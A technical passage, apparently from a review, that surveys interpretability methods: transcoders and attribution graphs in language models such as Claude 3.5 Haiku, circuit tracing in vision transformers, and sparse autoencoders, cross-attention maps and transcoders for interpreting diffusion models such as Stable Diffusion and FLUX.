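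A feature's effect on an MLP neuron can depend on which other features are active, so no single number describes the connection. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), where *a* and *b* are the activations of two features. Raising *a* from 0 to 1 has no effect if *b* is 0, but raises the output by 1 if *b* is 2. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an experiment on one text might therefore show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, without revealing whether English surnames would do the same.

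### Transcoders

Their solution is the transcoder, the sparse substitute for an MLP that Turner and colleagues later used in their one-layer model. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input *x*, so only the error term in the loss changes:

$$L=\|\text{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

Here *ŷ* is the transcoder's prediction and *z* lists the activations of its features. Each feature has an encoder vector *e*, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector *d*, which it adds to the residual stream. An ordinary MLP neuron also has these two vectors. A transcoder is in effect a much wider MLP in which few units are active at once.

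Because the transcoder takes the MLP's place, nothing nonlinear except normalisation lies on the direct path from a feature *s* in one layer to a feature *t* in a later one. On the same token, the first contributes to the second

$$z_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

The term in brackets is a virtual weight. It is the same for every input, so the contribution changes only with the activation *z*. If the activation is 3 and the virtual weight is 0.4, the contribution is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

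Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random features of each kind, taken from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter language model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. They could also interpret some transcoder features from weights alone, by multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token. For one feature in GPT-2's first MLP, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments of mainly Polish surnames, such as "kowski".

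However, these weights belong to the transcoder, not the network. A transcoder could predict an MLP's output accurately but compute it differently than the MLP does.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

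$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k\to \ell}\,z^{k}$$

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that with single-layer transcoders, each layer's transcoder tends to relearn a feature that persists through the network, so one concept appears as a string of separate nodes. For an analogy between capital cities, single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer.

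The cross-layer transcoder's shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. With single-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter path leaves it out.

### The local replacement model

A transcoder deals with the MLPs but not with attention or normalisation, which also depend on the input. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each input, which they call a local replacement model:

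1. Run the original network on the input and record its activations, attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features.
3. At each layer and token, add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction as a fixed error term.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The result reproduces the original network's output exactly for that input. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold each feature has to pass to become active, and a feature's input before that threshold is a plain sum.

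Suppose a source feature has an activation of 3. It acts on a later feature at the same token through the residual stream, with a weight of 0.3, and through an attention head, with a weight of 0.2. The head's attention to that token is 0.5. Ignoring normalisation, the total weight is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the edge between the two features is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the later feature also receives −0.5 from another feature and 0.1 from an error term, its total input is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8.

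Calculating all such edges gives an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that computes these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. They note that one backward pass from a feature gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it, whereas earlier methods removed features one at a time or relied on approximations.

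The exactness applies only to a single input. On another text, the source feature may be inactive or the head may attend elsewhere, and the edge of 1.2 disappears. By contrast, the weights between two of InceptionV1's curve detectors describe their connection for every image and position. In the attribution graph, only the 0.3 that passes directly through the residual stream is comparable, and interference makes many of those virtual weights misleading.

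Virtual weights are easier to interpret when the analysis is limited to a narrow subject. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on two-digit additions, most of the virtual weights made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had positive weights to features for a sum ending in 5.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They labelled the important features and grouped similar ones by hand.

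In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote the word "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing that last group instead produced answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

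The change in the answer is stronger evidence than the changes in other features, because the procedure clamps activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph by construction. The procedure also keeps attention patterns fixed. Arora and colleagues provide some independent support, since they found a similar Texas step for this question in Llama using ordinary neurons.

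### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes. Part of the difficulty is that the transcoder is imperfect. Its normalised reconstruction error on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing all the MLPs without error terms gave the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. (The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence.)

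The error terms in a local replacement model account for what its features fail to reproduce, but nobody can interpret these terms. In the graph for one malware request, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

Attention is a bigger gap, because the graph takes the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not why the head attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older work on small attention-only models explained this case better. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but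 doesn't explain how the model picked that option.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because something has switched off a feature for declining to answer. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent, but a pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of edges.

The remaining graph is a fair guide to cause and effect between nearby layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

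Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on a task that earlier researchers had partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. The earlier study had found MLP neurons that, for any starting year, promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire's graph for this prompt contained features that respond to larger numbers in a sequence. But the most influential one promoted roughly the same end years for every starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature affected the prediction only for starting years between 6 and 14. Many such features could together produce the same behaviour as the neurons, but someone reading only this graph would not find the general rule. This may be partly because Goodfire chose the features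 from a single prompt.

### The residual replacement model

Images make the graphs much larger. A vision transformer with 16×16 patches usually has 196 patch tokens and a class token, so each pair of features has 197 × 197 = 38,809 possible connections between tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) simplifies the graph by training an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, averaging each feature over all the tokens, and connecting features in neighbouring layers without representing the attention and MLP layers between them.

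The researchers first checked whether the features were interpretable. They annotated 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer, in three networks (a standard ViT image classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP). They also ran a blind comparison between the features and the networks' original neurons, using 640 visualisations per layer. The researchers and 16 students with no background in the field rated each visualisation as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Both groups rated the features clearly higher than the neurons in every layer. Middle layers scored lower than early and late ones, partly because their features represented abstract concepts, such as the gap between two objects.

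The neurons here seem to be coordinates of the residual stream. These are largely arbitrary, so one would expect them to do badly. The result is good evidence for using SAEs on the residual stream but weak evidence about whether SAEs beat MLP neurons.

Early features looked meaningless in whole images but became clear when the researchers viewed the most active patches. One feature detects L-shaped corners but is inactive when a corner crosses a patch boundary. A convolutional filter with overlapping windows doesn't have this problem.

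Some features resembled InceptionV1's curve detectors. On artificial images of curves, each curve feature in the ViT's second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all the angles. Other features responded to position, regardless of what the image showed. These position detectors picked out single patches, rows or columns in early layers and broader areas in later ones, probably because attention had mixed the information. Together, the position detectors covered the whole image.

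### Finding circuits in the residual stream

To connect the features, the researchers estimate how much an earlier feature *u* affects the score *m* of a class through a later feature *v*:

$$I(u\to v)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\;\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\;(u-u')$$

where *u′* is the earlier feature's median activation. If *u* is 2 above its median, each unit of *u* raises *v* by 0.5, and each unit of *v* raises the class score by 0.3, the importance is 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3. The search starts with the most important features in the last layer and works backwards, at each layer keeping the features with the strongest effects on those it has already chosen. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers also apply a correction to them.

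They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, using the same formula for faithfulness as Arora and colleagues and averaging over circuits of different sizes:

| Faithfulness (%) | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Neuron circuit, with both improvements | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Feature circuit, with neither | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Feature circuit, with both improvements | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

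The improvements are the backward search through chosen features and the gradient correction. With both, the ViT's feature circuits had a faithfulness of 94.1 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for its neuron circuits. The choice of units and the tracing method both made a large difference.

High faithfulness means that the selected features can largely reproduce the class score, but it doesn't establish that the connections between them are right. To test the connections, the researchers removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured the fall in its features in later layers. The fall averaged 54.5 per cent for the ViT, compared with 35.6 per cent for random circuits. An older method adapted from convolutional networks did slightly better on this test, at 57.2 per cent, although its faithfulness was only 56.3 per cent. The evidence for the connections is therefore weaker than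 the evidence for the features.

Even so, the individual circuits are plausible. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contain features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, features for round fruits by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. In the circuit for one curve detector, colour contrast feeds a line detector, which feeds a simpler curve detector and then the more complex one. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order.

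The circuits also helped the researchers reduce the ViT's reliance on misleading clues. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the ViT's circuit for one such photograph contained a graffiti feature. The researchers found similar misleading features for seven classes and removed them. The network became better at distinguishing real examples of a class from images that contained only the misleading clue (the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), while its overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. Each removed feature came from a single image, but the benefit extended to others, which is evidence that the circuits identify something the network relies on.

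### What averaging over tokens loses

Suppose an image has two patches, and the features for "green" and "round" each have an activation of 2 on one patch and 0 on the other. Each feature's average is 1 whether the two are active on the same patch, as for a green apple, or on different patches, as for a red apple beside a leaf. The diagram can't show this difference, even though the network can use it.

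Averaging also affects the edges, because each edge adds up the effects between all pairs of tokens. If a feature on one patch raises a later feature by 0.5 and the same feature on another patch lowers it by 0.5, the edge is zero. Both effects may still be important, like the pairs of weights that cancelled out in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

The researchers argue that many of these interactions are redundant because neighbouring patches carry similar information, and that the averaged diagrams resemble those for convolutional networks. Both kinds of diagram show which parts are connected, but the diagrams of InceptionV1's curve detectors also showed where each input had to be. The arc in the 5×5 grid was the main clue to how the later unit worked. The transformer's curve circuit has the same sequence of parts but not their spatial arrangement, and it applies to only one image at a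 time.

The averaging hides how the class token gathers information from the patches, which the researchers acknowledge could matter. The method also links one layer's features directly to the next layer's, so a circuit doesn't show whether attention or an MLP made a connection.

### Cross-layer transcoders in vision transformers

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tried the language-model approach on images. They trained cross-layer transcoders on two CLIP vision transformers, one with 32×32 patches and one with 16×16, using three image collections and three ways of enforcing sparsity. The transcoders accounted for roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the variation in the MLPs' outputs.

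The harder test was to replace the MLPs and let the errors build up from layer to layer. These are the results for the model with 32×32 patches, with 128 features active per token:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 61.65 | 80.42 |
| All 12 layers replaced, class token only | 61.74 | 80.86 |
| Last five layers replaced, all tokens | 62.08 | 80.44 |
| All 12 layers replaced, all tokens | 51.12 | 68.90 |

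Replacing the MLPs for the class token alone did not reduce accuracy, but this is a lenient test because the other 49 tokens kept their real MLPs, and the class token could still collect accurate information from them through attention. Replacing the MLPs for all tokens lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Single-layer transcoders did slightly better in that case, with 53.89 and 70.10 per cent, so the cross-layer design had no advantage in accuracy. The model with smaller patches lost less accuracy with two of the three kinds of sparsity. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy fell from 84.34 to 83.12 per cent with the best kind and to 70.78 per cent with the worst.

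Chatzoudis and colleagues then asked which layers contribute most to each MLP output. If *cᵢ* is the part of the reconstruction *ŷ* that comes from layer *i*, the layer's share is

$$\frac{c_i\cdot\hat{y}}{\|\hat{y}\|^2}$$

For example, contributions of (3, 0) and (1, 2) add up to (4, 2), so their shares are 12/20 = 0.6 and 8/20 = 0.4. The shares always sum to 1, but a layer has a negative share if its contribution points against the total. Most of each patch token's output came from features in the same layer, while contributions to the class token were spread over many layers.

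To check the shares, the researchers removed the layer with the largest share from the reconstruction of the final MLP's output. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.54 to 74.94 per cent, but it was 80.56 per cent when they kept only the four layers with the largest shares. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-100, where keeping only the top four layers lowered accuracy from 61.31 to 59.96 per cent, almost as much as removing the top layer (59.68 per cent).

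These shares rank whole layers without identifying the features involved, so they are much less detailed than the Dallas graph. The transcoders also leave attention unexplained, as they do in language models. Chatzoudis and colleagues plan to add attention heads and to trace how simple visual features combine into concepts across layers.

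## Why do diffusion models resist filter inspection, and what is used instead?

Researchers don't read the filters of diffusion models as they read AlexNet's and InceptionV1's, although many diffusion models contain ordinary convolutions. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, the U-Net in Ho and colleagues' diffusion model starts with a convolution that turns the noisy image into a stack of perhaps 128 channels. The U-Nets in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL also start and end with a convolution, and *ScaleCrafter* (2023) notes that all three arrange their convolutional layers in a similar way. These filters are no more complicated than an image classifier's, but they multiply different inputs, and later layers use the results differently.

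### Latents, noise and timesteps

Stable Diffusion's denoiser works on latents, so each filter in its first layer has one slice per latent channel. One can still plot the slices in grey, but must run the decoder to see what a positive weight on the third latent channel looks like. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the result depends on the rest of the latent. In this respect, the first layer of a latent diffusion model resembles the second layer of an ordinary convolutional network.

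The input also contains noise. If *x* is a clean patch, *n* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel and σ is the noise level, a filter *w* responds with

$$w\cdot(x+\sigma n)=w\cdot x+\sigma\,(w\cdot n)$$

The last term has a standard deviation of σ‖*w*‖. The vertical-edge filter from earlier has a norm of about 2.45 and gives a response of 4.9 to a sharp step. With σ = 0.5, noise typically shifts that response by about 1.2, so the edge stands out. With σ = 4, the shift is about 9.8, twice the response to the edge. The filter's picture still shows which patch it responds to most, but early in generation most of the channel's activity is noise. The network can find the edge only by combining many positions, which it does in deeper layers.

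The denoiser has the same weights at every step, even though a nearly clean image needs different treatment from pure noise. Many U-Nets adapt by normalising the activations *h* in each residual block, then rescaling and shifting every channel by amounts that depend on the step *t*:

$$h'=s_t\odot\text{norm}(h)+b_t$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose a channel has a normalised activation of 0.5 and a ReLU follows. With a scale of 2 and no shift, the result is 1. If the shift at another step is −1.5, the sum is −0.5 and the ReLU outputs 0. The channel's outgoing weights are the same in both cases, but at the second step they have no effect. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* cites a test in which removing this mechanism worsened a U-Net's FID by more than 2 points. (FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better.) The scales and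 shifts don't depend on the noisy image, so a researcher could calculate them and read a separate set of weights for every step, but this would multiply an already long job.

Text prompts also complicate filter inspection. In Stable Diffusion, they enter through cross-attention layers, where each image position supplies a query and the words supply the keys and values, so the weights alone don't determine which words affect which part of the image.

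### First filters of pixel-space models

Some diffusion models work directly on pixels, so their first filters could be shown in colour. A literature search found no published picture of these filters in a diffusion U-Net, though one may exist. Filter size may be part of the reason, since a 3×3 filter makes a picture of only nine pixels, compared with 121 for one of AlexNet's first filters.

Related denoising networks suggest that noise alone doesn't make first filters unreadable. *CDLNet* (2021) describes one whose filters look Gabor-like in the first few layers, noisier in the middle, and increasingly Gabor-like after that. In *Gabor is Enough*, Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang (2022) restricted a denoising network's filters to Gabor functions, and it performed almost as well as the best popular convolutional denoisers of the time. These networks imitate an older algorithm that builds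 images from a dictionary of patterns, so a U-Net's filters could still look different. In *Scratching the Surface*, Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues (2026) report that a convolutional network's first filters reflect the sharpness, noisiness and colours of its training images. This is a reason to expect training on noise to have some effect on the filters.

The closest thing to an inspection of first-layer weights concerns diffusion transformers that work on pixels. The design in *Back to Basics* (2025) applies an ordinary vision transformer's patch embedding to noisy 16×16 patches of 768 numbers each. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how strongly the embedding matrix *W* transmits each principal component *uᵢ* of clean patches:

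$$g_i=\|W u_i\|^2$$

Apart from a constant, this is the square of the energy profile that Chowers and Weiss calculated for convolutional networks.

The result depended on what the network had to predict. Liang and colleagues compared networks that predict the clean image with networks that predict the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. Eight components account for 90 per cent of the variation in clean patches, but it takes 668 to account for the same share in the velocity. In the clean-image network, the first 64 components received 61.5 per cent of the total gain and the last 64 received 0.04 per cent. In the velocity network, they received 10.0 and 7.0 per cent, close to the 8.3 per cent that each group would receive if the matrix applied the same gain to every component.

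Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a network that outputs the velocity needs information about the noise at its output, so the residual stream has to carry the noise and the first layer can't filter it out. The velocity network also generated very poor images (an FID of 139.83, against 10.19), so its first layer could look unselective simply because training failed. However, four velocity models that trained successfully send the noisy pixels to the output by a separate route, and their patch embeddings were selective. The first 256 components received 86.5 to 98.0 per cent of the gain in these models, compared with 41.7 per cent in the plain velocity network.

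These findings don't transfer directly to U-Nets, which have long connections from early layers to late ones. Those connections could let noise bypass the middle of the network, but they probably also make training favor first-layer filters that preserve it.

Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, built a small diffusion model that people can understand from its weights. It describes a noisy image *x* with a dictionary Φ of patterns and a list *z* of activations, which it finds by minimising

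$$E(x,z)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-\Phi z\|^2+\gamma(\sigma)\Bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i|z_i|+\tfrac12\,z^{T}Mz\Bigr)$$

The denoised image is Φ*z*. The first term measures how well the patterns fit the input, and the sum keeps most activations at zero. γ adjusts the balance between them to the noise level. The matrix *M* contains a weight for every pair of patterns. A negative weight lowers the total when both patterns are active, so each makes the other more likely.

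After training on greyscale photographs, the dictionary consisted of Gabor-like patterns, and *M* linked patterns that lie along the same line, which explains how the model joins separate dashes into a contour. The model denoised almost as well as standard diffusion networks. But a large fraction of the entries in *z* had no connection to the image, so they have no picture and can be understood only through their links to other entries. The model shows that a network can learn to remove noise and still have readable weights, but they are readable because of its simple structure, which standard U-Nets lack.

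### Channels in a convolutional denoiser

*Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) studies a U-Net that avoids most of these complications. The network works on 64×64 colour images, has no attention layers, and receives neither a prompt nor a timestep. Its layers are 3×3 convolutions followed by normalisation and a ReLU. It is about as similar to InceptionV1 as a diffusion model can be, but the paper still studies its activations instead of its filters.

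They averaged each channel over all image positions and measured how evenly the activity was spread over the *d* channels:

$$\text{PR}(a)=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i|a_i|\bigr)^2}{d\sum_i a_i^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all channels are equally active and 0.25 if only one of four is active. It rose in the blocks that shrink the image and fell in the middle block and the blocks that expand the image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network separates image structure from noise, and that it starts to remove noise in the middle by silencing the channels that mainly carry noise.

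Some of the middle block's 512 channels are active for most images, while others respond to only a few. The images that most activated four of the selective channels showed regular grids, birds on branches, cylindrical objects filling the frame, and dog faces. So researchers can label at least some channels of a convolutional denoiser as they labelled InceptionV1's, although these four are chosen examples and nobody tested the labels on new images.

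To find out what the 512 averages represent together, the researchers generated new images while repeatedly adjusting them to match the averages of a chosen photograph. The results resembled the photograph in layout and in details such as texture. Images with similar averages looked alike, but not always because they showed the same object. Dogs, for instance, were grouped by pose rather than breed. This is good evidence that the averages contain much of what matters about an image. It is weaker evidence about what individual channels represent, because the researchers never changed one channel at a time.

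### Cross-attention maps and bottleneck directions

Researchers can use cross-attention to connect the words of a prompt to parts of the image. At each image position, the model divides its attention among the words. The shares for "cat" across all positions form a heat map, which researchers can average over heads, layers and denoising steps. Tang and colleagues used cross-attention maps in 2023 to attribute regions of an image to words, according to the review of earlier work in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026).

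These maps are easy to make because the model already computes the shares. They show where information from a word goes, but not what the information is or whether later layers use it. A large share has little effect if the word's value vector is small. The text encoder also mixes information between words before the denoiser receives them, so the vector for "sofa" may contain information about the cat.

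The matrices that process the prompt are somewhat easier to interpret than other weights because their inputs come from known words. Mazur and colleagues mention one method that edits these matrices directly to remove a style or reduce a bias, and another that splits the product of a cross-attention layer's value and output matrices into directions that represent concepts.

Other researchers looked for directions in the bottleneck, the innermost layer of the U-Net. If *h* is the bottleneck's activation and *d* is a direction for smiling, replacing *h* with *h* + *cd* during denoising should make a generated face smile, with *c* setting the strength. A simple way to find a candidate direction is to subtract the average activation for faces without a smile from the average for faces with one. Mazur et al. credit Kwon et al. and Park et al. with finding, in 2023, bottleneck directions that edit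 image attributes.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues' results suggest why the bottleneck is a good place to look. As the noise level changed, the vector of channel averages changed direction less in the bottleneck than anywhere else, so a single edit there has a better chance of working at many denoising steps. But their U-Net was small and took no text prompt, so this may not hold for Stable Diffusion.

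A successful edit shows that the direction can change the image, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction. Some of what the activations contain may also be unrelated to the image's content. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) found that Stable Diffusion's U-Nets have a learned signal for position, unusually similar activations in the corners, and some abnormally large activations. Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that padding the borders with zeros gives deep layers information about location, which a purely convolutional network otherwise shouldn't have. The padding could explain part of what Loos and Linhardt found.

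### Sparse autoencoders across denoising steps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from activations alone, so researchers don't have to choose an attribute before looking for its direction. Researchers have trained SAEs on several U-Nets and used the features to edit images or remove concepts. One group found SAE features in a U-Net's bottleneck that influence the gender, age and race of generated people. Olson and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion with SAE features, but they changed its text encoder, so their results don't show what the U-Net represents.

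The main difficulty is that a U-Net's activations change from step to step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier solutions. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each step and matched the features afterwards. Surkov and colleagues trained one SAE at a single step and reused it at the others. In TIDE, Huang and colleagues gave one SAE the timestep as an extra input. Separate SAEs can adapt to each step, but matching their features is risky because even two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. A shared SAE avoids the matching but still produces a separate list of feature scores for each step.

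Yeung and colleagues wanted each feature to describe a whole denoising run. They recorded what the cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net added at each image position, at six of the 50 steps. Training one SAE on the six vectors joined together would waste effort. Suppose something appears at the third recorded step and stays, giving the values (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The SAE has to reproduce the same fact four times. They therefore predicted each vector from the previous one and kept only the error:

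$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

If we predict no change between steps, the example becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which a feature active at only one step can describe. Reversing the calculation turns the feature back into one direction per step.

This SAE, with 3,840 features and about 50 active at a time, explained 31 per cent of the variation in the errors, compared with 18 per cent for an SAE trained on the raw vectors. On the raw activations, it explained 47 per cent and the raw SAE 58 per cent. As expected, each SAE did better on what it was trained to reconstruct. The timing of the features is more informative. Even when the researchers measured change by simple subtraction instead of with their fitted predictions, 59 per cent of the new SAE's features made at least three fifths of their total squared change between two neighbouring recorded steps, compared with 37 per cent for the raw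 SAE. The researchers also switched the prompt partway through generation and report that they could tell when the switch happened from the few features that changed most.

The method can show when a change occurs but not which earlier features produced it. It also leaves more than half of the variation in the raw activations unexplained.

### Tracing circuits in FLUX

Mazur and colleagues adapted transcoders and attribution graphs from language models to trace connections in FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that makes an image in four denoising steps. The first 19 of its 57 blocks keep image and text in separate residual streams, each with its own MLPs, and exchange information between them through attention. The remaining 38 process both together.

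The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, and gave each 49,152 features. Because the MLP's inputs change so much during denoising, each transcoder first rescales and shifts its input by amounts that depend on the denoising step. Without this adjustment, the transcoders for text had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

The timestep also affects the connections between features. Before FLUX adds an MLP's output to the residual stream, it multiplies the output by a gate, a list of numbers that depends on the timestep and a summary of the prompt. Suppose one feature writes (1, 1) and a later one reads the direction (1, −1). The connection between them is 1 − 1 = 0 if the gate is (1, 1), but 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 if the gate is (2, 0.5). So the strength of even a direct connection can vary with the timestep and prompt, though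 the feature vectors stay the same.

As in language models, the graphs hold attention patterns fixed and include error terms. Each graph explains the input to one target feature at one image position (or word) and one step. With 1,024 image positions, graphs for image features had a median of 10,356 vertices. The researchers then summed each feature's contributions over all positions, which left about 900 to 1,000 vertices, and pruned the weakest. Summing can hide effects that cancel out, but the software keeps a map of where each feature was active. The averaged circuits for vision transformers lack such a map.

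A pruned graph for an image feature is far from complete. On average, features accounted for 46 per cent of the target's input and error terms for another 30 per cent. Most of the rest came directly from the noisy image and the prompt or was lost in pruning. For text features, features accounted for 84 per cent of the input. The graphs also leave out 41 of the network's 57 blocks (the 38 merged blocks and the last three two-stream blocks).

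#### From prompt to image

Mazur and colleagues made graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. At the first step, 89.9 per cent of the influence in the graphs came from the text stream. By the last step, 94.6 per cent came from the image stream. The share of connections between the streams fell from 14.9 to 2.0 per cent over the same steps. Some shift is inevitable, because the image stream contains only noise at the start. Earlier work that didn't use circuits had also found that prompts matter mostly in the early steps.

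An experiment confirmed the timing. Suppressing text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of images, while suppressing them in the last two left it in all 36. The graphs for FLUX.1[dev], a related model, showed a similar shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image stream's share reached only 63.9 per cent, so the prompt seems to stay influential for longer in that model.

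#### Interventions with blind labels

The researchers tested ten predictions from their graphs by generating images with and without changing some features. Annotators compared each pair without knowing which change had produced the new image, and chose from a fixed set of answers. Three people labelled five of the experiments, and one person labelled the other five. This is a stronger test than choosing persuasive pictures, but the predictions came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they aren't a random sample of what the method finds.

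The interventions are also extreme. The researchers multiply a feature's activation, often by a large negative number. Multiplying an activation of 0.5 by −80 gives −40, a value the feature could never have by itself. An effect at that strength shows that the direction can influence the image, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal strength.

One experiment used prompts that mentioned a baseball bat. The graph contained concept features, active on the words "baseball bat", and context features, active on related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the context features left an object that was shaped like a bat but not identifiable as one in 87.5 per cent of images, compared with 27.1 per cent for the concept features. When a vision-language model repeated the labelling, the first figure was 37.5 per cent, because the model still classified many plain sticks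 as bats. The figure for context features was still the higher of the two, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the labeller.

In another graph, a text feature active on the word "dog" had negative connections to cat features. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in 2.8 per cent of images. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1 per cent. The combined intervention used different strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text feature.

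The most careful comparison used prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which FLUX often paints red. The researchers suppressed an image feature for red along with three text features, and varied only how they chose those three. Each row of the table covers 240 images:

| How the three extra features were chosen | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
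| No intervention at all | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only, no extra features | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

The graph's features did best, but for colour their lead over features that are often active together with the red one was not statistically significant. Their advantage was that they destroyed fewer objects, but this shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points when the vision-language model did the labelling. A single prompt, for a blue strawberry, accounts for 30 of the roughly 33 objects that the graph's features destroyed. So the graph probably helps in choosing features, but a much simpler statistic, how often features are active together with the red one, works almost as well.

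Other interventions gave less control than the features' labels suggested. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the text stream had features for emptiness, but strengthening them raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 per cent. For prompts that asked for five objects, the unmodified model drew an average of 5.31. Strengthening features for "three", "four", "five" and "seven" gave averages of 4.33, 5.49, 6.44 and 8.05. Features for larger numbers therefore produced more objects, but the averages didn't match the numbers in the labels.

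### Diffusion language models

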